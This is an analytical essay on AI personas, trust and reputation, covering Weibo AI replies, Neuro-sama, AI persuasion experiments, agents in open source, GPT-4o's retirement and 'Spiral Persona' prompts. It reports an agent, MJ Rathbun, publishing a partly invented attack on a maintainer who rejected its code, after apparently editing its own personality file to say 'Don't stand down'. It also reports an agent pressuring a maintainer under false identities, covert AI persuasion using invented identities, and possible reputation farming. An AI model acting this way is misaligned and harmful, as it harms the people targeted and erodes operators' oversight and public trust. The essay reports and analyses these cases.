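In 2024 the Chinese platform Weibo offered its top influencers an AI agent that uses the influencer's own account to reply to comments. *Do AI replies help influencers engage with their audience?* (Levitt, 2026) describes how Yang Gao of the University of Illinois and three colleagues studied 225 influencers who turned it on that summer. Each reply carried an "AI Agent" tag beside the influencer's name. Influencers could turn the agent on or off but couldn't approve its replies or choose whom it answered.

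The resulting paper, *When Influencers Delegate Replies*, compares commenters who received an AI reply with commenters on the same posts who received none. It covers 22,645 commenters over July and August. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the second group's behaviour from the change in the first group's, so a general rise in commenting doesn't count as an effect of the replies.

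The average person in the sample commented on 0.29 posts a day. Receiving an AI reply raised this by about 0.10 to 0.16, depending on how the researchers matched the two groups. The lower figure amounts to commenting on about one and a half more posts over two weeks, after which the effect faded. The effect was roughly three times as large for loyal fans as for other users, and smaller for more commercial influencers.

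The commenters probably knew that software had answered them. The researchers showed an example reply to 300 other people in China, and 83% thought AI had written it with little or no involvement from the influencer. Gao told Levitt that people who receive such a reply "still feel the human touch". If he is right, followers' attachment to a human celebrity extended to software using the celebrity's name. The result may not apply to a persona like Fern, which has no human celebrity behind it.

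An earlier Weibo study, in which the bot posted under its own name, had more mixed results. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) reports that other people engaged more with posts the bot commented on, but users did not post more overall.

The 2024 comparison also has a weakness, because the other group received no replies. A reply normally triggers a notification, which may bring people back to the influencer's page no matter who wrote the reply. But the effect was larger when replies were relevant, prompt and close to the influencer's style, whereas a reminder alone should work equally well whatever it contains. The agent's replies were not always relevant, and when one follower asked what was in a prize pack, it wished them luck.

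Novelty may explain part of the effect. For posts by the same influencers in November and December, a first AI reply raised commenting by at most 0.03 posts a day, about a quarter of the summer figure. The people in the later sample may have commented less to begin with, which would exaggerate the decline. People who received a second reply at least two weeks after their first still commented more in the following week than similar people who received none.

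An AI's ability to answer everyone may also be less useful than it seems. The agent answered only about 5% of comments, and its replies had more effect when a post had fewer of them. If an influencer had already answered someone personally, a later AI reply under the same post had no clear effect.

### Neuro-sama and its developer

Neuro-sama is an AI VTuber, a streamer who appears as an animated character. Most VTubers are people, but a language model writes Neuro-sama's words and a text-to-speech program speaks them. Vedal, a pseudonymous British programmer, first built it as a bot that played the rhythm game osu!, and he has streamed it as a talking character since 2022. Its streams openly present it as an AI. In 2026 it had about a million followers on Twitch, 1.13 million on the Chinese video site Bilibili and 926,000 subscribers on YouTube, though many people probably follow it on more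 than one site.

In January 2026, Vedal's channel briefly had more paid subscriptions than any other on Twitch. It also broke its own record for the longest Hype Train, an event that lasts as long as viewers keep giving money, according to Tubefilter's *It's happening* (2026). The Daily Dot's *An AI-powered VTuber has become the top Twitch streamer* gives the channel's total as 296,482 active subscriptions, almost four times as many as Jynxzi, the human streamer previously in first place.

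This figure greatly overstates the number of people who chose to pay, because Twitch viewers can buy subscriptions for one another. Each subscription lasts a month unless someone renews it. *Vedal987 hits 162,000 active Twitch subscriptions and becomes the platform’s most-subscribed channel* (Spilled), which describes an earlier point in the surge, reports that the channel went from about 7,500 subscriptions to more than 150,000 in five days, and that about 158,000 were gifts. A few thousand viewers could have bought all the gifts. *Jynxzi dethrones Vedal987’s AI VTuber Neuro-sama as most-subscribed Twitch streamer* (Horetski, 2026) reports that Jynxzi had regained first place by 26 January. The 7,500 subscriptions before the surge are probably a better guide to regular support, and they amount to less than 1% of the channel's Twitch followers.

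Even so, the channel shows that people will follow an openly artificial character for years and spend money on it. Vedal attributed the character's appeal partly to novelty and partly to the chaotic things it says that a person wouldn't, some of them "stupid" or "mean". A character can be popular for this reason even if nobody believes what it says. Viewers can still come to feel that they know it. The survey in *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) asked viewers whether they could sometimes predict Neuro-sama's reactions and whether it seemed to have a coherent personality.

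The money goes to Vedal's channel. He built the software, and by 2023 running Neuro-sama was his full-time job. Some donors may be supporting his work or joining a communal record attempt rather than rewarding the character, and subscription totals don't show how many.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Neuro-sama's viewers know they are watching an AI. Many followers of Emily Hart and Yang Mun did not know those personas were AI-generated, and people in an experiment by University of Zurich researchers did not know they were reading AI-generated comments. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted these comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost four million people where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds.

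*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a preliminary write-up, describes how the team's software generated 16 possible replies to each post. A language model judged the replies in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content. The account then posted it after a delay, typically of about 15 minutes. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system.

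| Version | What the AI had to work with | Share of comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 17% |
| Personalised | The post, plus guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model trained on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Comparison | Comments by ordinary members | 3% |

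Personalisation made almost no difference. The team's accounts gained more than 10,000 karma, and no member of the community raised concerns that an AI might be writing the comments. Reddit was more suspicious and removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*.

The percentages may overstate how persuasive the AI was. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, leaving out those that were later deleted. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, this would raise the apparent success rate. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, but the comment count probably includes comments on deleted posts and several comments in the same discussion. That rate is still nearly three times the human one, but the AI posted only the best of 16 attempts, while ordinary members' comments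 include hurried ones.

Invented identities may also have helped. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. An openly artificial account could have made the same arguments but couldn't have claimed those experiences. The article doesn't separate comments that relied on an invented identity from those that didn't, so we can't tell from it how much the identities contributed.

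The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and told the community in April 2025. The researchers admitted breaking the community's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify this. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, because the team had deceived and manipulated people without their consent. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University feared lasting damage to the community, since members could no longer assume they were debating people.

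The university's ethics committee had recommended changes to the experiment, but its advice wasn't binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*. The lead researcher received a formal warning. When the moderators asked the university to block publication, it replied that it had no power to do so and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also apologised and permanently stopped using the data. The results have never gone through peer review, and other researchers can't check them.

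### Persuasion without a relationship

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI persuasion in four experiments, with 6,923 people who had agreed to take part and 18,978 conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

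The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across all the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders made more false claims.

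A public persona can use this advantage more fully in direct messages, where each follower gets a separate conversation, than in short posts written for thousands of readers at once.

Another experiment measured action by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers. The money was real, but the sum was small and the researchers had given it to participants only minutes earlier.

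The persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the participants and had to rely on their arguments. Trusting a persona means expecting it to be right before it has given any reasons. Someone who trusts Fern accepts its next planting date without a 300-word defence of it. An experiment in which people argue with a stranger can't measure this kind of trust.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus, and neither group's effect on donations was detectable.

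A persona with regular readers could have an advantage because it can repeat its message before its effect wears off. But Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research, and readers may tire of the repetition.

### What a label changes

Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. This fits their own results, because if people respond to the number of claims in a message, a label doesn't remove any of them. A label should matter more when readers have to take a persona's word for something, as with Fern's trowel.

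It also matters when people find out that a persona is an AI. If it is labeled from the first day, they can decide whether they want to follow an AI, but if they find out after a year of reading, they also learn that someone has been misleading them. Trust came up in some of the roughly 1,500 comments on the Reddit moderators' announcement, but the members had learned about the AI and the deception at the same time, so their reactions don't show how they would have treated an honestly labeled account.

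### The study that is missing

| Evidence | Did people know it was an AI? | What the evidence records |
|---|---|---|
| Weibo replies | Yes, from a label | Comments on later posts |
| Neuro-sama | Yes | Followers, subscriptions and gifts |
| Zurich experiment | No | Publicly acknowledged changes of mind |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The researchers did not tell them | Opinion ratings and small donations |

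The two cases where people knew they were dealing with an AI show only that people followed and liked it. The experiments that measured belief or action didn't tell people whether they were dealing with an AI. None of this evidence shows whether people who read a persona for months, knowing it is an AI, come to believe it or act on its advice.

A year-long experiment could test this. Researchers could recruit keen gardeners who agree in advance that they may not learn until later who writes their advice, and randomly assign each of them to one of three accounts. The first would be an AI account labelled as AI from the start. The second would use the same AI and the same posts but add the label only after six months. A human expert would write the third. During the first six months, any difference in trust between the two AI accounts would be due to the label. The next six months would show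 how late disclosure affects an established relationship.

The researchers would have to measure the four outcomes separately. They could record whether people still open the posts and ask them how much they like the writer. They could also ask whether people believe specific claims, including a few harmless errors that the account corrects later. To measure action, they could look at what people buy with their own money and plant in their gardens.

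The experiment would need to be large. If 20% of one group bought a recommended plant and 25% of another did, the researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half dropped out during the year, they would have to recruit about 6,600 in total. They would also need to question the people who stopped reading, because if those who distrust AI leave first, the remaining readers will make the AI accounts look more trusted than they are.

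## Can an AI agent earn a reputation that gets it access?

An open-source software project publishes its code for anyone to read, copy and change. Its maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which changes go into the official version. Someone who wants to contribute sends a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can discuss, reject or merge into the code. Much of this work happens on GitHub, a site that displays each account's past contributions.

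Maintainers use a contributor's record to decide how to treat the next pull request. They get more submissions than they have time to review, so they may read code from a familiar name first. After several good changes they may check the next one less closely, and eventually they may let a regular contributor merge code anywhere in the project without anyone else's review, even if nobody outside the project has heard of that contributor. An AI persona with a million followers still needs a maintainer's agreement to change any of the code.

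The 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, is the best-known abuse of such a record. A contributor called Jia Tan spent years earning the project's trust and then added a backdoor, hidden code that lets an attacker in. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) notes that people suspect a nation state. In Intel's *The Burden of Security in Software Maintenance*, John Kjell recalls that at first nobody knew how many people were involved. He also mentions a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation about people who left comments around GitHub to farm reputation. People were doing this before autonomous agents, which can make it much faster.

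### Kai Gritun

A GitHub account called Kai Gritun opened on 1 February 2026. Within days it had sent 103 pull requests, or proposed code changes, to 95 repositories. These led to 23 commits, or recorded changes, in 22 projects. Projects that had accepted or were still considering its code included the development tool Nx and a software kit from the internet company Cloudflare.

Kai Gritun's GitHub profile did not mention AI. Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database, found out when Kai Gritun emailed him and introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent. It cited "6+ merged PRs" on OpenClaw and offered to work on PouchDB's open issues, starting small to prove its quality. It did not ask for money in the part of the email that CSO Online quotes, but the account also advertised paid help with setting up and running OpenClaw.

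Socket, which employs Lawson and published the case, sells security tools to software developers, so it has a commercial interest in making such accounts sound dangerous. It observed only that an agent sent a great many pull requests, human reviewers accepted some of them, nothing in the code was malicious, and the account advertised paid services. Socket inferred from this that the agent was reputation farming, but the same facts fit ordinary self-promotion. A human freelancer looking for clients might also contribute to well-known projects and then mention the work in an email.

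Socket argues that the agent's instructions are "almost beside the point", because anyone who builds trust quickly can turn it into influence or revenue. This argument about incentives is sound because, under the earlier formula for a good name, a persona that can regain its standing within days has very little to lose from a betrayal. Someone sending one pull request a week would need about two years to send 103.

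The comparison with XZ Utils makes Kai Gritun's record look stronger than it was. The account's 23 commits were spread over 22 projects, so hardly any maintainer had seen its work twice. This record might persuade a stranger to open an email, but Jia Tan gained access to XZ Utils through a long relationship with that one project, and Kai Gritun had nothing comparable.

The count is also hard to reconcile with six merged pull requests on OpenClaw alone. The email's claims may be exaggerated, or the commits may have been recorded under other names, which can happen when a maintainer reworks a contribution before merging it. CSO Online published its report on 16 February, when the account was barely two weeks old, and did not name an operator.

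### MJ Rathbun's rejected pull request

In the same month, another agent tried to contribute to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteer maintainers were already struggling with poor AI-written code, as Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the case. Their policy required each new contribution to have a human who could show that they understood it.

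The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the agent's pull request addressed an issue labeled "Good first issue", about a possible small speedup. Maintainers leave such issues for beginners. Scott Shambaugh had spent longer measuring the problem and writing it up than fixing it would have taken, because he wanted a new programmer to learn from it. He closed the pull request.

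MJ Rathbun then published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had looked up Shambaugh's contributions and personal information, and it used these and some invented details to accuse him of hypocrisy, insecurity and prejudice against AI. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including "Public records matter".

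The agent later apologised in the GitHub discussion and in another post, but left the attack online. Shambaugh told it that such behaviour would normally mean an immediate ban, but he chose to wait and see. The agent kept sending pull requests to other projects. The maintainers eventually decided that the speed-up depended too much on the particular machine to be worth including, so they would not have merged the code from a human either.

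### Did anyone tell it to attack?

MJ Rathbun was active on GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. Shambaugh found that the agent published the attack 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch, and he takes the pattern as good evidence that it was running autonomously. Like posting times on Moltbook, this pattern doesn't show who chose the task, because the operator could have sent a one-line instruction in the seventh hour without disturbing it.

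The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and described the agent as a "social experiment". Its task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told it to schedule its own reminders to check mentions, find projects and send code. It also had instructions to blog often, so that the operator could read about its work instead of answering messages. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me".

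According to this account, the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. Once the agent reported angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional". (One line of the statement literally reads that the operator did tell the agent what to say. The surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing.)

The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the file where OpenClaw stores an agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and not be an asshole. It also included the line "Don't stand down". OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when that line had been added. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting an AI model to misbehave often takes elaborate tricks to get past its safety training, and this file contained none.

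He estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval. This includes cases where the operator had written a combative personality file and cases where the agent had made the file more combative over time. He gave a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent or prompting a chatbot by hand.

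These odds are one well-informed person's judgement, and much of the evidence for the first explanation over the second comes from the operator. A financial motive is also possible, because someone launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency token an hour or two after the story became popular on Hacker News, although Shambaugh thinks opportunists probably made it. To support the 5% figure, he cites an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. This appears to be Li's figure, which relies on the doubtful timing measure.

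Before the operator came forward, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* had warned that people were overhyping AI agents, and pointed to human activity on Moltbook that passed for AI behaviour. The operator's private messages and the agent's logs might have settled whether this agent acted on its own. But according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the virtual machine and the rented server the agent had run on.

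### Damage from an account with nothing to lose

MJ Rathbun had no standing in matplotlib, and its post attacking Shambaugh did not get it any access. The post could harm him even if readers did not trust the agent, because it cited his real contributions and most readers had no time to check the agent's interpretation of them.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of his second post (2026). Commenters generally sided with the agent where someone had linked directly to its website, and did so less where people had read his account or the full GitHub discussion. The figure is his impression, not a systematic count, and people who comment may differ from those who only read. He called the agent's attack "ineffectual" in his first post and "effective" in his second. Both descriptions are reasonable because the agent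 failed to get its code merged but persuaded some readers that he had treated it unfairly.

The episode then led to a second false account of Shambaugh, when Ars Technica published an article containing quotations he had never said or written. He guessed that a chatbot had invented them because his website blocks AI programs. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotations, and the reporter apologised. Readers left more than 1,300 comments under its statement.

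Shambaugh treats this as an example of reputation working properly. Ars Technica depends on readers' trust, so it had a strong reason to correct the error. MJ Rathbun gained nothing from its name that a scandal could take away, and its anonymous operator could abandon the character and start another without carrying over any blame. This is the problem of cheap pseudonyms again. The agent's GitHub profile eventually carried a notice that it would "cease all activity indefinitely", and Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record.

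Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared. He already knew that the writer was an AI agent, had removed his personal information from data brokers' files, and could spend hours that day writing a reply. Someone who found such a post months later, perhaps after an employer had seen it, would have a harder time. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent under test had used false identities to pressure a maintainer.

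### How maintainers judge contributors now

By March 2026, many maintainers had less time to judge contributors. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes volunteers whose inboxes were filling with AI-written security reports that lacked specific details. Even a worthless report takes time to check. As more of them arrive, maintainers will be more tempted to judge a submission by the account that sent it, while agents are making account histories easier to fake.

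Matplotlib's rule deals with this by making an agent's own record irrelevant. An agent with fifty excellent contributions elsewhere still needs a person who understands the code. The rule saves maintainers from assessing each agent, but they first have to recognise that a contributor is an agent, and Kai Gritun's GitHub profile would not have helped them do that.

Other maintainers keep watching an account after accepting its code. In May 2026 a maintainer of vue-i18n, a translation library for web applications, removed a contribution already in the project because the contributor's account had changed its name and then disappeared. Backlist's *vue-i18n reverted a PR after a suspicious GitHub account rename/delete pattern* (2026) reproduces his explanation. He had found nothing malicious in the code, but he thought the account changes might be preparation for an attack.

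His caution may have left some users waiting for a security fix, because the contribution he removed adapted a fix for a known flaw to another version of the software. Changing a name is also weak evidence of bad intent, as Jean Phil's six usernames show. Deleting the account is more worrying for a maintainer, because it leaves nobody to answer questions if the code later causes trouble.

An attacker may not need to earn a track record, because Git, the software that tracks changes on GitHub, lets anyone making a commit enter any name and email address as the author. An attacker can therefore make new code look like the work of a developer the maintainers already trust. The Record reports that attackers forged developers' identities this way in the Shai-Hulud campaign.

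Researchers from a group called Deep Specter raised the problem with GitHub, which told them that this is a property of Git and not a flaw in GitHub. GitHub pointed them to two optional protections. Developers can sign their commits with a private cryptographic key, and they can turn on Vigilant Mode, which flags unsigned commits that carry their name. The developers whose identities the attackers forged had not turned these on.

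GitHub also records which account uploaded each commit, and nobody can forge that record. But the commit page doesn't show it, and it stays public for only about 90 days, so a maintainer looking into a contributor with a two-year history could check only the last few months.

Signing makes it harder to claim someone else's record, but does little against an agent that builds its own. An agent can hold a key as easily as a person can, so a valid signature doesn't establish that a human is behind the account. Eugene Neelou, who heads AI security at Wallarm, told CSO Online that projects should not ban AI contributors. He wants them to check automatically where each change came from and whether it followed the project's rules. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and their operators traceable and liable.

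Neelou's approach would reduce the value of a farmed reputation, because a trusted account's code would face the same checks as a stranger's. It would work best against mistakes and known kinds of attack. Maintainers would probably still have to rely partly on what they know about the contributor when code is hidden as carefully as the XZ Utils backdoor, which was found only by accident. Shambaugh's approach would have helped him find MJ Rathbun's operator, but it depends on platforms collecting information about operators and on operators not lying.

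### ERC-8004 and formal ratings

A GitHub record is largely a by-product of writing software. *ERC-8004*, one of the standards Gatta and colleagues applied their model to, is an attempt to give AI agents a reputation system of their own. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed it in August 2025 as a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public record that no single company controls.

The standard has three registries. The Identity registry gives an agent a lasting entry that others can look up. The Reputation registry holds feedback from clients, and the Validation registry holds the results of independent checks on an agent's work. Most software that uses this information runs outside the blockchain, so each client can decide how much weight to give a rating or a check.

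*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ERC-8004 as the first "permissionless" trust layer for agents, meaning that nobody has to approve those who take part. This openness also lets in false ratings. An operator can create ten blockchain addresses, register an agent with one and praise it from the other nine. A rule against rating your own agent wouldn't stop this, because the nine addresses appear to belong to other people.

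The blockchain can establish that a particular address posted a rating and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the address belongs to a real customer or that any work took place. Fees raise the cost of cheating only slightly. If posting a rating cost ten cents, a hundred false ones would cost $10, which is trivial for an agent trying to win a $1,000 job. A client could count only ratings from addresses she already trusts, but a newcomer to the market has no way to decide which raters to trust.

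So far, few agents have any ratings worth faking. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* counted the clients of about 34,000 registered agents.

| Number of clients | Agents | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32,686 | 95.2% |
| 1 | 1,473 | 4.3% |
| 2 to 4 | 144 | 0.4% |
| More than 4 | 35 | 0.1% |

About nine in ten of the agents that had any clients had exactly one. A single client is very weak evidence of good service, since it could be the operator using a second address.

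Mass registration explains only part of the inactivity. About 61% of the agents were registered in batches, and 98% of those were inactive, but so were 94% of the rest. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* concludes that the system currently works more as infrastructure for identity and reputation than as a mature network of agents that trust one another. This may still overstate how well it works for reputation, since so few agents have a record that a client could learn from.

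In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that the registered identity doesn't include the language model that runs the agent, a problem that more use would not solve. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies. Under ERC-8004, all those models could have shared one set of ratings, which would have been as poor a guide as Fern's old posts were after its model changed.

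The registry would not have helped Shambaugh much either. He was not one of MJ Rathbun's clients, and the Reputation registry was not designed for complaints from non-clients. The agent's entry could have led him to a blockchain address, but not necessarily to a person.

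## What can end a persona's standing, and can its audience prevent it?

A persona can lose its standing because its audience loses interest, or because something such as an account suspension cuts it off from people who still care. An operator whose followers have grown bored has to win new ones, while one who regains a suspended account may find most of her followers still there.

| What happens | Effect on the audience | Example |
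|---|---|---|
| The platform suspends the account | Cuts the persona off from it | Emily Hart on Instagram, o1 on Reddit |
| Someone reveals that the persona is an AI | Drives away people who feel deceived, while others may stay | Miquela, which survived its unmasking in 2018 |
| A thief takes over the account | Cuts the operator off, while the thief can still reach it | Truth Terminal |
| The novelty fades | Destroys it, usually slowly | lajello between its rounds of visits |
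| The operator changes the model | None at first, but people may leave if they dislike the new voice | Fern, after its switch to a cheaper model |
| The operator stops | None at first, but people forget the persona | The many silent agents on Moltbook |

A suspension does the least damage if the operator has another way to reach people. Jean Phil's fans found the character under a new handle, and an operator with a mailing list could write to everyone on it. If the operator has no other way to reach them, a long suspension has the same effect as the operator no longer running the persona.

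Theft of a persona's account can be worse than suspension because the thief can profit by betraying the followers' trust, while the operator loses her future income. Followers may not know that someone else was posting and so blame the persona.

An audience can do something about several of these losses by protesting against a suspension, spreading warnings about a thief or paying an operator who is thinking of giving up. It can't do much about fading novelty, because its own members are the ones getting bored.

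### GPT-4o's removal and return

The best-documented attempt by users to save an AI character involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and which became the default model in ChatGPT. People talked to it in private conversations, and some came to think of it as a friend. Unlike a public persona, it had no public account or followers.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. A spokesperson said GPT-5 would replace the other models so that users would not have to choose a model for each task, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes the release notes and describes the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest complaint in a Reddit discussion with OpenAI's staff.

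OpenAI changed its mind within a day. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that subscribers to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he added that OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to offer older models. The following week OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the standard menu for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

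On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again under the hashtag #keep4o, but OpenAI's release notes confirm that it removed the model that day. Business, enterprise and education customers could still use GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

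The 0.1% figure makes the remaining users look fewer than they probably were. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay discussed below, uses an estimate of 190 million daily ChatGPT users in 2025, and 0.1% of that is 190,000 people. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether the percentage covers all users or only subscribers, and free users had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August. If it covers all users and one in twenty paid, 0.1% would be 2% of those who could choose the model.

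### Attachment or paying customers?

Many protesters described a personal loss. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English comments on the switch to GPT-5, quotes a Japanese user who called the old model "a friend of my heart" and had cried all morning. Other users it cites complained that the new model reasoned badly or contradicted itself.

Two studies counted such themes in larger samples. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) classified 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, such as companionship, and 13% expressed practical dependence on it, for instance because the user had built a business around it. Of the 192 posts about practical dependence, 93 also expressed attachment. Well over half of all the posts fitted none of the study's ten categories.

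*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 57,000 posts by theme. Of these, 14.9% were about experiences with GPT-4o, 15.3% were complaints or other views about OpenAI's response and trustworthiness, and 9.7% were about users' rights and the governance of AI. By then the protest was at least as much about how OpenAI treats its customers as about GPT-4o's character.

Both studies sampled people who chose to post about GPT-4o, so neither shows how common attachment was among its users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. But some of the first complaints in August 2025 may have accurately described a faulty product. Altman admitted that the software that chose which version of GPT-5 would answer had broken on the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

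A simpler explanation for GPT-4o's return is that OpenAI didn't want to lose the paying customers who complained. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* links the decision to customers leaving. OpenAI also restored the model only for paying users, even though free users, who had no subscription to cancel, could be just as attached to it.

Both explanations can be true, since attachment can be the reason a customer threatens to leave. If 50,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would cancel without GPT-4o, retiring it would lose OpenAI $1 million a month in revenue, and keeping it would make commercial sense if the extra cost were lower than that. That loss would shrink if most of those subscribers came to like a newer model. OpenAI gives a similar account of both decisions. It restored GPT-4o after some Plus and Pro subscribers asked for more time to move their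 work and said they preferred the model's warmth. It then made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and easier to customise, and retired GPT-4o once most people had switched.

The protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months and influenced the style of its successors, but it didn't give users control over the model's future. By February, too few users wanted this particular character, rather than just a friendly chatbot, to change OpenAI's mind.

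A public persona would have some advantages in a similar dispute. Its followers all see the same posts, and it could ask them for help directly. But GPT-4o's subscribers were paying the company that made the decision, whereas Fern's readers pay Instagram nothing, and most of them would keep using the site if it suspended Fern's account. Their attachment would matter to Fern's operator, who couldn't reverse the suspension, but Instagram would lose very little.

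### Why Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, which writes the newsletter Claude's Corner, on 5 January 2026, but kept the model available to all paying users of its chatbot and to developers who ask for it. The company normally withdraws public access to a retired model, though it preserves the weights, the numbers that training produces.

Affection for Opus 3 was one reason Anthropic made it the first candidate for continued access. The company describes the model as "beloved by many users", both inside and outside Anthropic, and also calls it interesting to study and the most aligned model it had made up to March 2024. Since Anthropic's own staff shared the public's affection, it is unclear from the statement whether the public's feelings would have been enough without theirs.

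The model's stated wishes also played a part, though more in the newsletter than in the continued access. In its retirement interview, Opus 3 said it was at peace with retiring and hoped its "spark" would endure in some form. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. Anthropic warns that such answers can depend on the interview's context and on how much the model trusts the company.

Staff review and post the essays, and they also decide what the model reads before it writes one. Anthropic planned to try very short prompts, copies of past essays, and news. Changing any of these could alter what the newsletter is about, even if staff never edit the finished text.

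An earlier case suggests that a model's requests don't guarantee it a public role. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed generally neutral feelings about its retirement and asked for better support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic responded with a standard interview procedure and a pilot support page. The comparison with Opus 3 isn't exact, because Sonnet 3.6 hadn't asked for a newsletter.

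The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* lists user demand, safety and uncertainty about the moral status of AI as the company's reasons for keeping the model available. Anthropic has not promised to do this for other models, and it estimates that the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it keeps available. The newsletter's readers could not have influenced the decision to keep this model, because they subscribed after Anthropic had made it.

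### Users who copy a persona

Some users try to preserve a character themselves instead of relying on the company that runs the model. They save a description of it and its past conversations, then try to recreate it in another chatbot. Adele Lopez describes many such attempts in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a LessWrong post.

Lopez looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, for people whose chatbots seemed to have taken over much of their online life. In a typical case, a user announced that a persona had "awakened" in ChatGPT and posted a long manifesto that the persona had written. AI-written posts then gradually replaced posts about the user's earlier interests. Many of the personas wrote obsessively about spirals, so Lopez calls them "Spiral Personas".

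Users spread these personas in two ways. A "seed" is a short prompt designed to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. A "spore" is a fuller record that lets a particular persona continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds and found that about half produced the intended kind of persona, even on GPT-5.

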